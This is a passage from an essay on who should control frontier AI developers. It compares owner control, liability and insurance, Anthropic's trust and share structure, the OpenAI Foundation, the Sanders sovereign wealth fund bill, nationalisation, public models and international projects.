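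The proposal's weak point is that developers choose their overseers. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that under schemes of this kind developers would usually also pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient. Ball's collective penalty helps only if the commission is willing to use it, and revoking a licence would punish careful developers along with the careless one.

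California has tried a weaker version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early draft of the bill gave certified developers immunity from civil suits. The law the governor signed in September 2026 dropped that immunity. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Companies can pay the auditors who assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result.

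Ball's scheme leaves owners in charge, since a developer that refuses certification keeps control of its models and just stays exposed to lawsuits. But he concludes that no system of governance, however well designed, works without "virtuous leadership and prudent enforcement", which is close to what supporters of stewardship argue.

### A loss bigger than the company

Arithmetic can test the argument that owners will be careful because they bear the losses. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real risk.

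If a company worth $2 trillion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, the expected harm is $1 trillion. Shareholders have limited liability, so the most they can lose is the value of the company. Their expected loss is 1 per cent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, and other people bear the remaining $980 billion.

A delay that cost the company $50 billion and halved the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, so it would be well worth having. But it would save the shareholders only $10 billion, so they would refuse it if they cared only about money.

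The value in this example is realistic. Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November 2026 at a price that briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Victims of a catastrophe could collect far less than that, because the share price would collapse long before a court awarded damages. Anthropic had about $112 billion in cash at the end of June and expected about $79 billion from the share sale, which together would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the harm in the example.

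Insurance wouldn't fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks when the Financial Times looked into it, The Decoder reports.

The argument from incentives is much stronger for smaller accidents. If a model caused $10 billion of harm and the courts made the company pay for all of it, the owners would bear the whole loss and have good reason to prevent it. The argument weakens only when the harm exceeds the value of the company, because the owners can't lose more than that, and it weakens further as the harm grows.

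Founders share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, as a trustee or a civil servant would, so this shared interest is not a reason to give control to owners.

A better reply is that companies miss out on most of the benefits too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations to society. If a developer bears 2 per cent of the harm and receives 2 per cent of the benefit, then on average its decisions about whether to release a model may not be far wrong. But this doesn't solve the problem in the delay example, because the company would still bear all of the cost of making the model safer and get only a small share of the benefit.

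### Who else can say no

Defenders of company control have several ways to respond to this problem, and they differ in how much control they leave with the owner.

Relying on competition leaves each owner entirely in charge, but every competing company has the same limit on what it can lose. If five companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5 per cent.

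Stricter liability also leaves the owner in charge. In its comments on a *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI points out that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets companies choose their own precautions, since they often know best which ones to take. Victims now generally have to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Removing that burden would make a company more likely to pay, but it could not make the company pay more than it has. To get around this limit, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. This could work well if a smaller accident comes first,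 but a catastrophe might happen without one.

Compulsory insurance would give someone outside the company a say in whether it proceeds. Under a scheme from Trout (2024), developers would be strictly liable for AI disasters and pay a fee for each large training run, priced according to its risk. In the example above, a fee that covered the missing $980 billion would take almost half the company's value, so the owners would have a strong reason to make the model safer first, though they could still go ahead if they could afford the fee. If the law instead required developers to buy private cover, an insurer could stop a company by refusing to sell it, and so would in effect judge whether the company was fit to proceed. If the insurance industry cannot cover the largest risks, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban.

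Licensing makes the judgement of fitness explicit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of cover through catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a defined disaster, as a condition of their licence. Nuclear plant owners already face a similar requirement. They keep their plants, their profits and most of their decisions, but a regulator decides whether they are fit to run a reactor. Accepting this arrangement for advanced AI means accepting the version of the stewardship thesis that makes trustworthiness a condition of control, even though shareholders still own the company.

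## The case for independent trustees

In the earlier example of the $50 billion delay, shareholders would refuse a precaution worth $500 billion to the world because it would save them only $10 billion. Supporters of independent trustees want to give that decision to a trustee who owns no shares. The delay would cost her nothing, so she could weigh the whole $500 billion. Investors would keep the income, while she would hold the control rights for a stated purpose.

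Trustees with no financial stake in an AI company have no financial reason to rush a release, but they also lose no money if they approve every release without reading the test results. An owner at least has money at stake in those results. The case for trustees therefore depends on their legal duty, their reputations and how carefully they were chosen.

Independent trustees can gain control through voluntary agreements, which is an advantage over taking it from owners by law. If founders give a trust the power to elect directors and then sell shares on those terms, nobody's property has been taken, so even Nozick would not object.

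Grossman and Hart's theory suggests that investors might hold back if an outside body could decide what happened to their money. Anthropic's listing is a rough test of this. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that investors bought nearly $120 billion of stock in the listing and a private sale alongside it. Seven technology companies paid $26 billion of that for shares with no vote on general matters. Outside control evidently didn't deter these investors, but they may have paid so much because they doubt the trustees will ever stop anything.

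### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Delaware law doesn't rank the three considerations. It also protects directors' decisions about how to balance them if the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve the decision. Directors may therefore put safety first, but the law will seldom require them to.

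The purpose also limits the trustees, because it commits the company to developing advanced AI. A trustee who believed that nobody should build it would find little support in that purpose, though she could argue that responsible development means delaying a dangerous model.

The company has five classes of share, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
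| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, and generally has no other vote | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' joint company | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
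| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires one | Yes |

According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote. They and other suppliers also have power through their contracts, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner points out that having these rights does not mean that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, fall due within a year of September 2026, and even a trustee with no money at stake would have to consider those bills before pressing for a long delay.

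The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice gives a founder time to object, but not a veto. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill a majority of the board on their own.

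The trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can own stock. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $840,000 at the closing price on the day after the listing. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, according to Financial Express. These sums are small compared with the holdings of the founders, who each have nearly 240 million shares, worth around $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to raise the share price but doesn't remove it, since they may care a good deal about what the donations achieve.

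### The founders' share and its sunset

The seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so four of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the way Class A shareholders split, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder also has Class A shares with about 1.6 per cent of the total vote, so all seven together would have roughly 61 per cent if they agreed.

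The founders' share isn't diluted when the company issues new stock, because its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent. Under a sunset provision, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days begin, after which the company takes the share back without payment. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the listing that founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares to count as eligible.

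Five founders would therefore have to leave before the countdown started. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1 per cent. With three left, any two could direct that share on ordinary questions. Power is therefore held by fewer people as founders leave, until the structure removes it altogether.

After the sunset, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust would keep its four seats. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he describes it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The directors it had elected by October 2026 fit his description. They were Hastings, along with the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

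### Who can end the trust

If someone else can abolish a trust, its independence depends on that person. Published accounts differ on who could abolish this trust, partly because the documents changed.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the company's charter, concluded that the Class T share would last until the trust itself decided to convert it, which seems to contradict the announcement. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published by the pseudonymous writer loops in October 2026, shortly before the listing, also found no way in the charter for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the share required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock.

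Both accounts can be right, because the charter is only one of two documents. Anthropic had not published the other, the trust agreement, when loops wrote. He presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, as Anthropic had described in 2023.

On 28 October 2026, Mowshowitz concluded from the stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits a Business Standard report from a month earlier that employees would get a special class of stock to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In a November article on the final prospectus, Libnanews reports only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment.

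Mowshowitz's account is the most recent to name who could remove the trust. If he is right, outside investors cannot, which is the protection Anthropic has advertised. But the trustees would then keep their power only as long as the founders and staff consented, and these are the people they would have to resist if management wanted an unsafe release.

### If trustees and founders disagree about a release

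Suppose tests show that a new model can help a beginner break into hospital networks. The founders think their safeguards are good enough and want to release the model on Friday. All the trustees want a three-month delay.

1. The trustees have to find out. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. A normal release may not count as a transfer, because customers use the model without receiving a copy.
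2. The trustees can advise against the release. Libnanews describes their role as appointing directors and giving advice, and the founders are free to ignore the advice.
3. A director can ask the board to vote on a delay. If the trust's four directors all support it, they win by four to three. But directors owe their duties to the company, and the trustees cannot simply order them how to vote. If one of the four seats were vacant, the vote could be tied, and under the charter in force in October 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break the tie.
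4. If their directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others, subject to the extra approval for one seat.
5. The new majority can order the delay. If Amodei released the model anyway, the board could dismiss him, since the directors of a Delaware company normally appoint its officers. The trust cannot dismiss him itself.
6. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to vote out the trust's directors. They could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly.
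7. The founders could also threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do when its board fired Altman in 2023.

On paper, the trustees can win unless step 6 is available, but electing new directors could take days or weeks, and the founders could release the model that evening. A late victory would still be useful because Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls, but it would not help a hospital that had already lost its records.

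The trustees therefore have the most influence when they choose directors, long before a dispute. A director who already understands the tests and is willing to vote against the founders is more useful to them than the right to replace one who isn't.

People close to the trust's design have disagreed about how far the trust could go. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Both spoke before the trust had a board majority. Israel's answer would reassure an investor, but it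 should worry anyone relying on the trustees to stop a release.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval, Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The stake would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The company says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political contributions.

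The money might go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches", in a blog post quoted by Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

The fund addresses the earlier argument that the public deserves some of the income from AI, but it doesn't change who has control. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so unless the fund's rules provide otherwise, Anthropic's board will ultimately decide who gets the money. A worker who loses her job to Claude might receive a payment, but she would have no right to one and no say in whether Anthropic releases the next model.

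### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release without replacing anyone. This gives the foundation more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust has. In the hospital example, such a committee could stop the model on Thursday night if it knew about the tests.

Under the terms that California and Delaware obtained in October 2025, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive. This arrangement deals with the problem in step 1 and gives at least one person at the Foundation some distance from the company's management.

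The Foundation is less independent in other respects. Because the two boards overlap, most of its directors are supervising themselves. It also has a financial interest in the company through its large stake. That money is for charitable work, and no director can pocket it. But a delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would also cut the Foundation's stake by a tenth, and directors who planned to spend that money on curing diseases might care a great deal about the loss. Anthropic's trustees have no such conflict, since the Class T share brings no income.

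Like Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. They answer to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and can take them to court. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in those states have indirect influence over the Foundation, while people elsewhere have none. Even Californians generally can't sue a charity just because they think it has neglected its purpose.

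### Who can sue

A duty to humanity would be harder to enforce than a guardian's duty to a child, because the child, or someone acting for her, can go to court, while it is unclear who could sue on humanity's behalf.

Sir William Grant, an English judge, faced this problem in 1804. A woman had left her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Grant held that the trust was invalid because its purpose was too vague for a court to tell whether the bishop was carrying it out, and no beneficiary could ask a court to check. Charitable trusts don't need a beneficiary to enforce them because a public official, usually an attorney general, can do so.

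Several American states, including Delaware, now also allow purpose trusts, which serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The founding document can name someone to enforce the trust. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust, and said in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. These are odd choices if the trust is meant to protect the public, since it is supposed to restrain the company and its investors. An attorney general's authority over charities doesn't obviously extend to such a trust.

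The directors' duties have a similar gap. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November 2026. A group of worried citizens could raise that much, but the trust's Class T share, which has no claim on profits, would not seem to meet the threshold. The trust could presumably still sue if the company blocked its right to elect directors. Courts have heard related disputes, such as the one between Ben & Jerry's independent board and its parent company.

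Someone harmed by a model can sue for the injury, but she cannot go to court before it happens to hold the directors to their promise to benefit humanity.

In August 2026, the socialist magazine Jacobin published a proposal for using a purpose trust to govern AI. Purpose trusts can serve very different politics, because the legal form does not by itself settle any of the questions about accountability. The clothing company Patagonia has had one since 2022. The trust holds all the voting stock, which is 2 per cent of the shares, and a separate nonprofit holds the rest. The founder's family helps to run the trust. A purpose trust for AI could follow the same pattern and leave the founders' allies in charge. Or its founding document could let trade unions, universities or an elected legislature nominate the trustees, require the trustees to publish their reasons, and give an independent enforcer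 the money and the right to sue.

An independent enforcer would also have to be someone the trustees could not dismiss. Otherwise, they could end a lawsuit by replacing the person who brought it.

### Stewards who chose themselves

There is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of its mission. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is unusual in an industry where leaving pays so well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also points out that Anthropic spreads power among seven people, while SpaceX concentrates it in Musk. The founders also voluntarily gave a trust the right to elect most of the board.

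The obvious objection is that the founders are judging their own fitness. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that public shareholders must take that fitness on faith, because their votes cannot change the arrangement. It also notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member of Founder LLC. There may be a good reason for leaving him out. But if special fitness justifies the founders' votes, somebody should be able to explain why seven people have it and Mann, who has been at Anthropic since January 2021, does not.

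Some of the strongest critics share Anthropic's fear of advanced AI. Just before the listing, a group including MIRI president Nate Soares signed a statement condemning the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, replies that the signatories are seeking power too, because they want governments to restrict research and computing. That may be a fair complaint about their policies, but it is no reason to think Anthropic's founders are fit to control the company.

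The trustees have a weaker form of the same problem. The trust began with no trustees to vote, so people connected with the company must have chosen the first ones, and earlier trustees chose each later one. This doesn't prove bias, since someone has to choose the first trustees of any trust. Trustees who pick their own successors are also at least safe from investors who want to remove them. But a group that chooses its own members can share a blind spot for decades, and no outside body has to approve Anthropic's new trustees.

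When parents name a guardian in their will, a court lets other people object and can remove the guardian later. Anthropic's trustees could also allow objections to their appointments without changing the founders' votes. Before filling their vacant seat, they could publish a candidate's name, invite objections from people outside the company, and answer them.

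## The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership want citizens to own advanced AI through a government they elect. They argue that citizens bear the risks, so they should share the gains and have a say in the decisions. Voters have no say in replacing one of Anthropic's trustees, for example, because the remaining trustees choose the replacement. People use the term "public ownership" for four different things.

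Giving citizens a share of AI companies' income requires only a fund. The government could hold stock in the companies on citizens' behalf and pay out the earnings without voting at shareholders' meetings.

A public body with a share of the votes can influence what a company does, even if those votes bring in no money. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a US Senate campaign plan, calls for democratic control of "50%+1" of the board. One of its precedents is Norway, which has both stock in the energy company Equinor and seats on its board.

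Under outright nationalisation, the state owns the whole company, so officials take over the decisions about training and release that founders and directors make now.

Building AI publicly does not require taking anything from private owners. Public institutions train their own models and offer them alongside the private ones, much as a town can run a library without closing its bookshops.

### What justice and democracy would justify

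Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, develops two arguments from justice and two from democracy. They support different kinds of ownership.

One argument from justice is that AI companies have privatized a common resource, the public's data, and owe the public compensation. Furendal accepts that this does not justify changing who owns the companies, because a basic income or a capital grant for every young adult could provide that compensation.

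The other argument from justice concerns future automation. Welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, and neither an unemployed worker nor the machine that replaced her pays income tax. A government could tax capital or land more heavily, but many people see taxes as confiscation of what they have earned. Furendal therefore sees an advantage in public shareholding. A translator who lost her work to AI would receive a dividend as part-owner of the technology that replaced her, so nobody could call her a parasite on its developers.

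That advantage depends on how the public gets its shares. If the government buys them, or accepts them in return for a subsidy, the translator's dividend looks like any other investor's. If it takes them without paying, the owners will complain of confiscation as much as they would over a tax.

The arguments from democracy are about power. Furendal argues that the people who run AI companies have no public mandate, and that it isn't enough for their interests to match the public's. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing businesses. This argument would justify public seats on company boards or state-run AI companies.

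However, Dahl mainly wanted workers to govern the firms that employed them. Extending his principle to everyone a firm affects is a further step, and the principle would then also apply to banks and drug companies, unless AI developers are different because they have wider discretion.

The remaining argument, which Furendal finds the most compelling, is that AI companies could become so rich that governments no longer dare to restrain them. The companies might lobby against a safety law, or a government might never propose one for fear of losing investment and jobs. Taxes and regulation would then both fail, because the companies could weaken both. Public owners would at least be present when the company made its decisions.

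A company with that much influence might also win over the public's directors. Furendal concedes that where a state isn't democratically controlled, a small political elite could abuse collective ownership. His argument therefore works best if the public acquires its votes in the companies early, while the government is still stronger than they are and still answers to voters.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also judge public shareholding by whether citizens get a meaningful say. They criticise the Trump administration for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate, an example of how a government can own shares in its citizens' name without asking what they want done with them.

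### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. It would give the public both income and votes. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the hardware inside them or advanced robotics. The transfer would have five steps:

1. A company that combines AI with other business would have 90 days to separate them. Google's AI work, for example, would have to leave Alphabet.
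2. The AI company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and every existing owner's percentage would halve.
3. Whenever the company issued more shares, for example to its employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government. The levy would therefore recur, although the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes it as a one-time tax.
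4. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares, cast the votes, and use them to elect as many directors as it could.
5. Each year, Congress could draw 5 per cent of the fund's value, less running costs, for payments to citizens and for services such as health care and housing.

The president would appoint the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with the Senate's consent. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms and could not own a stake in the companies, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. They would in effect be independent trustees chosen by elected politicians, which answers the complaint about trustees who pick their own successors.

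The directors they elected would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them from legal challenge when they put these goals ahead of profit, but it doesn't rank the goals. A director could vote for a risky release to keep the company solvent, or against it to protect the public, and be within her duties either way.

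The rule about classes of stock would cover the special shares that founders use to keep control. If Congress applied it to Anthropic as it is now, and each class kept its current weight, the founders' special share would carry about 25 per cent of the general vote instead of 50.1. The government would also receive a share identical to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's. The trust and the commission would then have equal votes on four of the seven directors, and might need each other's agreement to elect any of them.

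Sanders says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, but the bill gives it no separate power to block them. Half the votes are enough to defeat a shareholder motion that needs a majority, but shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. In the earlier example, management might already have the authority to release the model that could help a beginner break into hospital networks. If the commission's directors hold half the board seats, they can only tie a vote to delay the release, so it goes ahead. To stop it, they would need a majority or a rule that no dangerous model may be released without the board's approval.

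Another clause forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. It responds to a natural worry, raised in the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, that government directors on every AI board could get rivals to act together. But developers often say they can't slow down unless their competitors do. A public shareholder in all of them would be well placed to arrange a joint delay, and this clause might make that illegal. An exception for safety would solve the problem, though courts would need to be able to tell a safety delay from a cartel.

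The bill has little chance of becoming law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Congress's researchers have warned that it could also face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, which would require no compensation, but a court might not treat it as one.

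### What each citizen would get

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. Shared among about 340 million people, that is roughly $20,600 each. The bill's 5 per cent payout would give each person about $1,030 a year, and a more cautious 4 per cent would give about $820.

The fund may struggle to finance its payouts. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that it cannot keep its votes and pay out large sums for long, because technology companies pay very small dividends. They reinvest their profits, so shareholders gain mostly by selling, and the bill would not let payouts force the fund to sell its shares.

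A 5 per cent payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Cameron puts the typical cash yield of technology stocks at about a tenth of what the plan needs. At that rate, each citizen would get around $100 a year.

If a later Congress let the fund sell 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake in an established company would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years, assuming the company issued no new stock. Each sale would exchange some of the citizens' voting power for money. Cameron also doubts that the companies would keep their value after the government took half of each one with the declared aim of being able to slow them down.

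These problems concern the promised payments and matter less to someone who mainly wants control. A fund could still elect directors even if it never paid anyone. A citizen who received $1,030 every year from a fund without votes would have no more influence over the next model than she has today.

### The offer of 5 per cent

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. Anthropic has suggested national funds that it hopes would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth, and Sanders's bill quotes this hope in its findings section.

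OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, which would be a version of this idea. Cameron describes it as a proposal for other large AI companies to contribute as well, but also cites a Washington Sun report that Altman privately denied having such a plan. President Trump told TIME in October 2026 that he "might" take a national stake. No offer has been settled, so the figures below only illustrate the scale of such a stake.

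If every company in Sanders's plan gave 5 per cent of its stock, the fund would hold about $700 billion, or roughly $2,060 a person. Paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give each person about $100. Even if the shares carried votes, they would rarely change anything at a company where the founders hold a majority of the votes.

A small stake could still be a good bargain for the companies. Kalash argues that it might cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up, and would let them say they are returning something to society. The companies may offer a stake for these reasons, which gives the public reason to ask what they expect in return.

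### Taking over the companies

In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars, the journalist Spencer Ackerman connects nationalisation with military dependence. He begins with the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. He finds it odd that an industry supposedly crucial to national security is also a bubble about to burst. If the government could not let such a company fail, it would have a strong claim to own what it paid to rescue.

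The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give similar ones away. They say the government should nationalize the companies if investors abandon them.

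It would then split them in two. Research and product development would become something like the US national laboratories, with Congress overseeing the work. The data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge. Executives and investors would get no large payout, and researchers would be paid in line with civil servants.

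Buying a failed company's assets avoids much of the argument about confiscation, because the owners have already lost most of what they had. But the plan only works if the companies fail, and in November 2026, a few months after the essay appeared, investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares. If advanced AI becomes enormously powerful and profitable, which is when control over the companies will matter most, the government will never acquire them this way.

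Low pay is another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders accept that unhappy researchers could leave for any private lab that still paid more. If those who left included the people who best understood how the models fail, the public would own systems it was less able to make safe.

Critics such as Thierer also expect public control to slow innovation. Furendal replies that voters should have a say in how fast AI develops, and that an international project on the scale of the Apollo programme could probably compete with companies for AI engineers by offering prestige as well as money. He adds that several companies now spend heavily on building models of roughly equal ability. A single public laboratory would save some of that money, but nobody else could then find its mistakes by testing a different approach.

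### Models the public builds itself

Schneier and his co-author prefer public models to Senator Sanders's plan for a public half-share in private AI companies. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they propose an "AI Public Option", in which a federal or state government would develop and run its own models. Private companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers.

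Switzerland already has such a model, called Apertus. Swiss public servants and university researchers built it with appropriately licensed training data and public supercomputers powered by renewable energy. According to Schneier on Security, it is far more transparent than the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models and complies better with European copyright rules, but can't seriously compete with them on performance.

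That weakness limits its effect on the market. A school choosing software to summarise letters may care more about privacy than about a slightly higher benchmark score, so Apertus could put pressure on a private supplier. But a drug company looking for new molecules will probably want the most capable model available.

Citizens can also ask more of a public developer. In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) complain that companies decide in secret what data to use and which values their models should reflect. They want governments and civil society to build models whose development the public can inspect and influence. Their example is SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages.

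But a public model does nothing to stop a private one from causing harm. If a company releases a system that helps criminals break into hospitals, the Swiss government can't prevent that by offering Apertus. The most a public laboratory can do is train officials who know how models work and can tell when a company's account of its safety tests doesn't make sense. Such officials would be valuable to a regulator, and training them may be a better reason to build public models than the hope of winning customers from OpenAI.

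### A project shared among countries

If the United States nationalised its AI companies, Americans might gain control, but most of the world would still have none, as Furendal notes. Cost is another reason for countries to work together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the computing centre for a leading model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

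Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments shared the cost of CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield thinks the comparison fails in one important way. Physicists from rival states can work together at CERN because their results have little military use, whereas advanced AI could be a strategic asset that each side would try to steal.

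He therefore proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which each partner country's access to the technology and contracts depended on how much it paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one, with 1 as the best score:

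| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgements, and he says researchers have reached no consensus. He ranks the national project last on misuse because one government could turn it against its own democracy, while several governments would have to agree to misuse a shared one. But he leaves out China, which could see an American-led alliance as a threat and race against it, much as it might against America alone.

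How much control the partners shared would depend on how votes were divided. At CERN, each member state has one vote, although rich members pay more. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Intelsat allotted votes according to investment, so the American member started with about 61 per cent of the votes.

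If the United States paid 60 per cent of the cost of an AI project and nine allies paid the rest, it would have 10 per cent of the votes under CERN's rule, which gives each member one vote, and 60 per cent under a simple version of Intelsat's, which ties votes to contributions. The United States would be very unlikely to hand over its best laboratories for a tenth of the votes, and the allies might see little reason to help pay for a project in which it held the majority.

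Under a compromise reached by Intelsat's founders, the American member could block important decisions alone but needed the support of others with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes to pass them. From 1973, the rules also capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. An AI project could similarly require broad agreement to start a large training run but let a minority order a pause.

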